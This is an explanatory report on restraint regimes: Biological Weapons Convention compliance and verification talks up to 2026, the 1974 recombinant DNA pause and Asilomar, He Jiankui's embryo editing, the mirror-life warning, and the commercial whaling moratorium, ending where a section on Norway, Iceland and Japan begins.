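The trilateral process had unusually good conditions. Russia had admitted the violation, its new president wanted good relations with the West, and two defectors had told the visitors where to look. But the visits required Russia's consent, which its armed forces did not give.

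Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme without its consent, but they needed four years and the help of a defector. Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it built biological weapons in the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council imposed inspections, backed by trade sanctions, and gave inspectors a mandate to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraqi officials denied having an offensive programme until July 1995, when inspectors confronted them with imports they could not explain. They admitted to having filled weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. The inspectors supervised the destruction of the main production plant in 1996.

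### The states that held back

The Soviet Union violated the convention on an enormous scale, but few countries followed its example. The U.S. State Department counted 186 parties to the convention at the end of 2024. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became widespread, as many commentators had feared they would. He gives the convention much of the credit. No government now admits to having biological weapons or argues that it may use them.

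Some of this restraint predated the treaty or developed outside it. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. France refused to sign in 1972 because the convention included no means of verification, but it banned the weapons under French law that year and did without them for the twelve years before it joined in 1984.

One common explanation is moral. People have long regarded poison and deliberate disease as especially vile ways to fight, and the convention's preamble describes the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The norm did not stop the Soviet programme, which looks like a strong objection to this explanation, but it did force the Soviet Union to hide the programme, and secrecy made the weapons less useful. A government cannot threaten an enemy with something it denies having. It must also trust tens of thousands of employees to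 keep quiet, and Pasechnik and Alibek did not. Russia's 2022 complaint relied on the same revulsion, because the charge would have had no force if people regarded biological weapons as ordinary arms.

The other explanation is that biological weapons have little military use. Generals want weapons whose effects they can predict and confine to the enemy, which is hard with biological weapons. A nuclear power has little need for another means of mass killing, and a small state would have to spend years learning to make biological weapons work, with a good chance of failing. This explains the American decision well but not the Soviet one, since the Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal and still paid for a biological one. The judgment that the weapons are useless is also partly a matter of opinion, and it can change when new technology makes them easier to build or control.

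The military judgement was probably the main reason the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The moral norm has probably mattered more since, because an official who proposed a biological weapon in most capitals today would have to argue against both the law and the settled view that decent governments do not have them. Neither reason was enough to stop the Soviet Union from developing them, because a few scientists, generals and party leaders could decide in secret and nobody outside could challenge them.

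The convention could also survive a defection. A secret stockpile does its damage when someone uses it, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet Union never used its new weapons in war. The treaty was therefore still worth protecting when the cheating came to light, and most other countries tried to strengthen it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In September 1991, before either Russia or Iraq had admitted to an offensive programme, the convention's members asked a group of experts whether anyone could verify compliance with it. The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that a combination might help. From 1995 diplomats negotiated a legally binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

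The draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites, with advance notice. A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation, and the organisation's executive council, where no state would have had a veto, would have decided whether to hold one. For the first time, an accuser would have had some chance of getting inspectors into a suspicious site without going through the Security Council.

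In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no amount of editing would save it. The US government's main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. It argued that too many sites could support a weapons programme, and that a violator could leave its secret laboratories off the list or clean up before a visit arranged in advance. The government also feared that foreign visitors might learn where American defences against biological attack were weak, or carry off commercial secrets from drug companies. Finally, it feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack the export controls that a group of mostly Western states maintained to keep sensitive equipment from suspected weapons programmes.

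Supporters, among them Britain and the rest of the European Union, replied that visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive and give honest states a way to answer suspicion. They said nobody had expected the protocol to prove a country innocent. The draft let a host protect sensitive information by covering equipment or limiting access, and chemical companies had undergone more intrusive inspections since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Each government would still have decided what to export. Some supporters also complained that the visits were weak partly because American negotiators had spent years weakening them.

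Suppose, to illustrate the argument about catching cheats with invented numbers, that five of 190 countries have secret programmes. Each year's visits have a 20 per cent chance of exposing any one of them and a 5 per cent chance of casting suspicion on any innocent country. In an average year, the visits would expose one cheat and cast suspicion on about nine innocent countries, which is roughly what the American government feared. But a country that cheated for ten years would have an 89 per cent chance of being exposed, since its chance of escaping every time is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Supporters argue that this risk would deter cheating. Their case is much weaker if a trick that fools the visitors once can fool them every time. Innocent countries would also need a quick way to clear their names.

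The American doubts about detection were reasonable, and some independent specialists shared them. The objection about secrecy was more awkward, because in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects that some arms control experts thought came close to breaking the convention, or did break it. The government insisted that the projects were defensive. That might well have been true, but the rule depended on purpose, and other countries had no more means of checking the purpose of these projects than the Americans had in Sverdlovsk.

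In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement. Rejecting a weak protocol would have been easier to defend if the American government had offered a stronger one, but it mostly proposed voluntary and national measures. The members did not formally return to verification for 21 years.

### The convention in late 2026

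The convention's closest equivalent to verification is a yearly exchange of information that began in 1987. States report on matters such as their biodefence work and any past weapons programmes, but nobody checks the reports. A record number of countries, more than 110, sent one in 2024, but many still send none. North Korea stated in its only report, from 1990, that it had nothing relevant to declare.

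In an April 2025 report covering 2024, the U.S. State Department concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the convention. It is less certain about Iran and China. It believes Iran still intends to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes, but admits that it has difficulty telling some permitted Iranian work from forbidden work. It is concerned about Chinese military research on toxins, and does not know whether China ever eliminated a biological weapons programme that, by its account, lasted from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so continuing any such programme after that would have been a breach.

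These findings are one government's conclusions about its rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. The accused governments deny them. In 2024 the United States acted on these findings by imposing sanctions on three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported them. The State Department does not report that this pressure changed anything in Russia.

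China's record under the ban on chemical weapons suggests what inspections might add to the ban on biological weapons. The chemical treaty has a permanent inspectorate, and China declared a small former chemical weapons programme to it in 1997. Inspectors had made more than 500 visits by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China has never declared a biological programme, and no inspector has the right to look for one. The comparison is limited evidence for inspections, because Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and kept some of its weapons despite being inspected.

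The stated aims of American policy have shifted since 2001. In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, told senators that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable to be effective (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). He also said that his staff were working on President Trump's idea of an AI system to verify the convention, and hoped to have it very soon. Software might well notice suspicious patterns in trade records or satellite pictures sooner than people do, but somebody would still have to visit the site to find out what the patterns meant, as Meselson's team did in Sverdlovsk.

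The convention's members have been negotiating again. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, including verification. It decides by consensus, so any one country can block the result, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions. The group held its ninth session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm in the formal meeting wording that they had accepted in private. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent everyone home early and told them to think about whether they wanted to be serious.

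The rest of the week went better. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because each paragraph remains provisional until the members accept the whole, and they had left the hardest questions until last. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the most contested issues. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help someone build a weapon. The same dispute contributed to the failure of the protocol in 2001.

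The draft would create one body to monitor new science and another to organise help for poorer countries, but it would not create inspections. On verification, it proposes another working group, and delegates spent part of August arguing over what that group may discuss. American diplomats questioned whether any arrangements the group considers could be legally binding, which seems inconsistent with DiNanno's call for enforceable agreements.

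The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. In a video message for the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If delegates agree on a text, it will go to the convention's review conference in 2027. If they fail, many governments may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks, and Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans only the use of biological weapons. The change might therefore make it easier to investigate an attack, but it would not help find a secret programme before an attack.

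## How did scientists pause recombinant DNA research?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic engineering experiment until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. The request had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have ignored it. The pause ended about seven months later at a conference in California, and safety rules replaced it. A few researchers later broke those rules.

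The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in their editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty. The scientists had little formal power compared with the states, but they also asked for much less.

### Joining DNA from different species

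To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut DNA from different sources with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut at a particular sequence, and then join the pieces. Some of these enzymes leave short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it came from. A biologist can therefore splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. A bacterium containing the plasmid copies the toad gene every time it divides, so a flask soon holds billions of copies.

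Scientists usually put recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared that a microbe carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus might escape and spread. Many of them had little training in handling germs. They moved cultures by sucking them into a tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, a former head of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

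In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He was considering putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. His student Janet Mertz described the idea on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Millions of people had received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but nobody had put its genes into a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

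Berg's decision to give up his tumour virus experiment did not bind anyone else, and such experiments were getting easier. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had used a new enzyme to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Boyer described the technique at a conference that June, and those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Other laboratories were requesting plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of these laboratories wanted to do the same kind of experiment as Berg's.

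### The letter

The Academy asked Berg to lead a study, and he met six colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they published the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which asked scientists to defer two types of work:

1. Making plasmids that would give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, including new combinations of resistance.
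2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. The rest of the field could carry on. They also asked the NIH, the main American funder of this research, to form a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

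Berg had at first wanted a committee of cancer researchers. Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the April meeting and threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him, Boyer and others to sign. The pause therefore had the public support of the people who had invented the method and stood to gain most from it. Reviewers at the Academy also changed the draft's emphasis from a sacrifice by its signatories to an appeal to all scientists.

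Some people went further than the letter asked. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. In France, the officials who reviewed research grants imposed a similar moratorium that summer. Others were annoyed. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson called the statement pompous, partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it seem to ban work he had done for years.

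The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed" despite such protests. Nobody inspected laboratories, but academic biologists had little to gain from cheating in secret. They earn credit for a discovery by publishing it, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. The claim of universal compliance is convincing only for open research, however, because military laboratories do not need to publish. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme at the time, and outsiders could not have known whether its biologists were observing the pause.

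### From a pause to graded rules

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 60 came from outside the United States, including five from the Soviet Union. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They argued for three days. When one working group proposed detailed restrictions, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they conceded they had too little experience. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, another organiser, asked him what had changed in six months.

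The British biologist Sydney Brenner championed a solution that became known as biological containment. Laboratories could use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the lab, so that an escape would do little harm. One group of scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria.

Such designs help because the chance that a bacterium escapes is multiplied by the chance that it survives outside. A ten-litre culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria. Suppose one in a million escapes, so ten million get out. If only one in 100 million of those can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 0.1. These rates are invented, but they show why a weakened strain could achieve more than a better air filter, and why the scientists worried about large cultures.

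On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the participants that their institutions could be liable for accidents, and that government would want a say in the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning a large majority voted to end the pause and go ahead with the work, with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter.

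The final version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), matched the strength of the precautions to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
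| Low | Putting most DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking on pipettes, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened hosts |
| High | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers, treated waste and air, rigorously tested hosts |
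| Too high for any existing laboratory | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Continued deferral |

Most scientists could now resume their work if they made it safer. Berg and colleagues called the ratings "interim assignments" and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. The same approach might suit other agreements.

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fuller guidelines came out on 23 June 1976, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as key to shaping the rules on both continents. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH grants, according to the National Library of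 Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

The NIH relaxed the rules once the danger began to look smaller. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Anderson and a colleague had brought evidence for this to Asilomar, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it. Experiments with the strain had also caused no known harm. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, and the NIH amended them four more times by the end of 1980.

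Nobody in 1974 had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules, so a short pause to get it was reasonable.

### Breaking the NIH rules

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria. This was a step towards making human insulin for people with diabetes, and other laboratories were racing to do the same. Ullrich used a plasmid that the NIH's advisory committee had approved in January but that the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, treats this breach of NIH rules as inadvertent and says the team learned of it on 1 March.

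The head of the laboratory, William Rutter, discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work after the NIH certified a different plasmid in April. The new plasmid was technically worse and, according to Cook-Deegan, less safe, so following the procedure slightly increased the risk here. Rutter and a colleague announced the achievement at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. The journal *Science* revealed the first attempt that autumn, and a Senate subcommittee questioned those involved.

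The breach delayed the team by only a few weeks. It probably did more damage to public trust, because Congress was then debating whether scientists could regulate themselves, and reporters uncovered a violation that the laboratory could have disclosed.

Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. In 1979 Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked a university committee for permission to try gene transfer on patients with sickle cell disease. A year later the committee had still not decided, and in July 1980 he went to Israel and Italy and treated two women with beta thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) describes him as the first scientist known to have tried genetic engineering on humans.

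The hospital committee in Israel had asked UCLA and the NIH whether the recombinant DNA guidelines covered Cline's plan. The committee approved a version without recombinant genes, but Cline used them anyway because he thought they were more likely to work and no more dangerous. He told the Israeli doctors afterwards by telephone. At about the same time, he applied for an NIH grant to study gene transfer in mice and wrote that designing human treatments would have to wait for the results.

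The NIH withheld $162,283 from that grant. It also required Cline to get its approval before any further human or recombinant DNA experiments, and sent a report of the case to every NIH institute that funded him. Cline appealed the penalty as too harsh and complained that UCLA's committee was slow and lacked expertise. The Departmental Appeals Board's ruling, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), held that a faulty process did not excuse breaking the rules.

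The NIH could penalize Cline because it funded him, even though he did the experiments abroad. It would have had much less power over a privately funded doctor. And the penalty came more than a year after the two women had received the genes.

### Why scientists complied

In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and their heads mostly knew one another. Mertz's conversation at Cold Spring Harbor led to a complaint to Berg within days. Researchers also depended on colleagues for enzymes and plasmids, so a plan to break the pause would have been hard to keep secret.

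Support from the Academy and well-known biologists made compliance look like the professional thing to do. The scientists also had a selfish reason to be careful, because if the experiments were dangerous, they and their staff would probably fall ill first.

Funders helped too, though mainly after the pause. The French grant reviewers acted in 1974, but the NIH had no recombinant DNA rules of its own until the conference ended. Its control over grants then put strong outside pressure on scientists to keep their agreement. After 1976 this pressure came close to ordinary enforcement, because the NIH both wrote the rules and paid for the research.

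The threat of legislation came later still. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily banned some of the research. None of the bills became law, but the threat gave scientists a reason to keep the NIH guidelines credible. It can explain little about why they paused their research in the summer of 1974, when politicians had barely noticed the subject.

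The pause probably held mainly because it was short. The letter promised a meeting early the next year, and scientists who waited were unlikely to lose a race because their competitors were waiting too. By the time of the meeting, the consensus was already weakening. Watson, who had helped to start the pause, wanted to end it after seven months without adopting the proposed restrictions, so it is hard to believe that everyone would have kept to it for ten years.

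### Who set the agenda?

Nine biologists from an activist group called Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter. They doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely by themselves and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed it.

Berg had chosen the participants, and the programme concentrated on laboratory accidents. It left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which much of the public particularly cared about. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), people often saw recombinant DNA as a step towards engineering humans, an idea that futurists had been promoting since the 1960s. The conference also did not settle who should profit from Cohen and Boyer's technique, which Stanford had applied to patent in November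 1974, during the pause.

Critics suspect that the scientists narrowed the agenda to protect their independence, and a later admission by Berg gives this suspicion some support. *Trust in Science* quotes him as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The historian Sheldon Krimsky argued that the organisers should have invited infectious disease experts, environmental groups and workers' health organisations.

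Krimsky also conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. Participants barely had time in three and a half days to agree on laboratory safety. If they had also had to settle the ethics of human engineering, they would probably have settled neither. The organisers thought they had helped to open the debate. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credit Asilomar with beginning an exceptional era of public discussion about science policy. The NIH opened its advisory committee's meetings to the public and in 1978 added more members from outside science.

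Public involvement did not cripple the research, though many biologists had feared it would. Scheffler (2025) finds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped make the commercial biotechnology industry possible there. Still, the quarrels of the 1970s were unpleasant enough to make Berg wonder about his own part in them. In 1977 he told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again (Distillations magazine, 2025).

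The critics are right that a small group decided a matter that affected everyone. But the narrow agenda made compliance easier, because the scientists disagreed mainly about risks they could measure. They could not have settled whether anyone should alter human heredity by measuring risks.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit. In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to try it in patients, citing Asilomar as a precedent. That December an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

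In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, which exposed healthy embryos to unknown risks even though doctors had safer ways to prevent infection. A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

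He Jiankui worked under very different conditions from Berg's colleagues. By 2018 thousands of laboratories used the CRISPR editing method, and a determined scientist could get embryos through a fertility clinic. The wait had no end date. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but nobody stopped him. The need to publish did not deter him either, because he only had to keep the work secret until the children were born, and he seems to have expected praise afterwards.

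The rule survived the breach. In 2019 Berg joined a call for a global moratorium, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But embryo editing is getting technically easier. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which can change single letters of DNA with less damage than older methods. Gefen (2026), in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*, notes that the researchers never intended the embryos for pregnancy. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely fears that the work may inspire rich people to try it anyway, according to Wang (2026), in *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*.

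Later that month a Cambridge team published a study that used the same method to investigate how embryos develop. The sociologist Joy Zhang says in Wang's report on the study, *人类胚胎又进行基因编辑，这次为揭示发育秘密* (2026), that the world still has no common standard for which kinds of embryo editing are permissible. Most scientists continue to oppose using edited embryos to start a pregnancy at present, but whether anyone would be punished for doing so depends on the country.

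### The call not to create mirror life

A newer appeal concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

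As in 1974, some of those who raised the alarm had been working towards the mirror life they now opposed. They also spoke up long before anyone could create it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years and describes the policy discussions as still emerging. The work would probably need several specialised laboratories and a lot of money, which gives funders more influence than they had over He Jiankui.

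The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make useful medicines, so scientists have to decide how far the research may go before it makes a living mirror cell too easy to build. Some want a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*), but no treaty forbids the work.

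The appeal not to make mirror life also lacks the short deadline that helped the 1974 pause. Scientists may never be able to show that a mirror bacterium is safe without making one, so the pause could be permanent. If the warnings are correct, the restraint is also open to single-breach failure, in which one successful violation destroys what the rule protects. China was able to tighten its law after He Jiankui's experiment, but governments might be unable to contain a mirror bacterium once it had spread.

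## Has the commercial whaling moratorium worked?

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. The suspension is still in force. Whalers killed about 66,000 whales in 1961 and about 1,200 in 2023, and some populations that had nearly vanished are now large. But Norway, Iceland and Japan found lawful ways to keep hunting. They also complain, with some justification, that the other members made a temporary measure permanent without scientific grounds.

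### A treaty written for whalers

Industrial whalers killed about three million whales in the twentieth century, according to NOAA Fisheries (2015). By the 1940s they had depleted one species after another, and governments feared that the industry would run out of whales. Fifteen countries signed a whaling convention in December 1946. The aim stated in its preamble was to conserve whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*).

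The convention created the IWC, in which each member has one vote. The Commission can set catch limits, close seasons and areas, and protect species. It does so by amending the Schedule, a list of rules that forms part of the treaty. An amendment needs three quarters of the votes cast. It must also be based on scientific findings and take account of the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

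Two provisions let a member keep whaling regardless of what the Commission decides. Under Article V, an amendment does not bind a government that objects within ninety days, unless that government later withdraws its objection. Once one government objects, the others have about ninety more days to do the same, so no country has to accept a limit that a rival has avoided.

Under Article VIII, a government may license its citizens to kill whales for scientific research. The government alone sets the number, and the rest of the convention does not apply to those whales. The licence holders must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so the meat can legally be sold in shops.

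A member can also withdraw from the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. The convention makes each member responsible for punishing its own whalers who break its rules.

### The quotas and the Soviet fraud

For its first quarter-century, the IWC let whalers kill far too many whales. It set one annual limit for the Antarctic in "blue whale units". One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, which yield roughly the same amount of oil. Crews could count any of these species toward the limit, including the last blue whales. The convention also barred the IWC from dividing the limit among countries, so their fleets raced each other for it every season.

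In 1954 the Commission's scientists advised cutting the limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, but the members would not agree to cut even 500. The limit fell steeply only after three independent experts assessed the stocks in the early 1960s, and by the 1965–66 season it was 4,500 units.

The Soviet Union ignored the limits. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstruct its real catches from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported 2,710. It killed 3,368 southern right whales, which whalers had been forbidden to hunt since the 1930s, and reported four.

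Soviet planners set each fleet's production target without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and a good year's output often became the next year's target. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and knew they were breaking the rules. One of their reports, on a North Pacific fleet in 1966, found that 73 per cent of the catch was illegal and that the fleet had still missed its target. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Antarctic fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon had to close because so few humpbacks were left.

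The false reports also led the Commission to make bad decisions. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and recorded many of them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum legal length so that they would take more females, which were already more depleted than males.

Other countries suspected Soviet cheating. The three experts found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out of their analysis. Norwegian whalers discussed the cheating among themselves in 1960, but Norway did not raise it at the Commission for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. Norway had proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed the plan until 1972. Even then, Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's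 observers, and some Japanese observers overlooked illegal catches while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. The Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov published the full story only in 1994.

Japanese coastal stations falsified records too, including records of Bryde's whales killed after the moratorium began. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that the Commission could do little to stop any whaling nation that wanted to cheat.

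This history gave the Commission a practical reason to prefer a total ban. Under a quota, an inspector who finds a dead humpback on a ship has to know how many the fleet has already killed to tell whether the catch was legal, while under a total ban one carcass is enough to prove a violation.

### The vote in 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC, whose members were still mainly whaling countries, refused. Over the next decade environmental groups encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join, and membership more than doubled.

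On 23 July 1982 the Commission adopted the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, which was 24 of 32. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union were among the seven opponents.

The amendment set every commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season in the Antarctic and the 1986 season for coastal whaling, which gave whalers more than three years to prepare. It also committed the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and then consider setting new limits. Indigenous communities could keep hunting for subsistence under separate quotas. The ban did not cover dolphins and other small species.

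According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but the other three countries, which mattered most, did not have to stop whaling. In the first Antarctic season under the moratorium, Japan killed 1,941 minke whales and the Soviet Union killed 3,028.

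### American pressure on the objectors

The United States had two laws it could use against countries that defied the Commission. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allowed the president to ban fish imports from a country that was weakening a fishery conservation agreement. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if the commerce secretary certified that the country was undermining the whaling convention.

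Japanese boats were then catching fish off Alaska worth far more than Japan's whaling. In November 1984 the two governments made a deal: Japan would withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States would not certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the secretary to certify Japan at once. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in June 1986. The following month, Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing its objection.

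The threat worked only briefly. Japan had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium to keep its right to fish in American waters, but in the 1987–88 season it sent its fleet back to the Antarctic with scientific permits. The United States certified Japan in 1988 and took away that right. This did Japan little harm, because the American government had already given nearly all the foreign quotas to American boats.

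The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing quota. Soviet whaling ended in 1987, which Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute to the moratorium and the high cost of running the fleet. Norway, under similar pressure, suspended its commercial hunt after the 1987 season. When Norway resumed whaling in 1993, the Clinton administration certified it but decided against trade sanctions, and no American president has banned imports from a country over whaling.

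Much of the moratorium's early effect therefore came from outside pressure. That pressure depended on one government, the United States, which cared about whales and controlled something the whaling countries wanted. Once it had no fish left to offer, the United States would have had to start a trade dispute with an ally over a few hundred minke whales to keep up the pressure, which it was never willing to do.

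### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed more than 44,000 whales under various exemptions by August 2024, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling.

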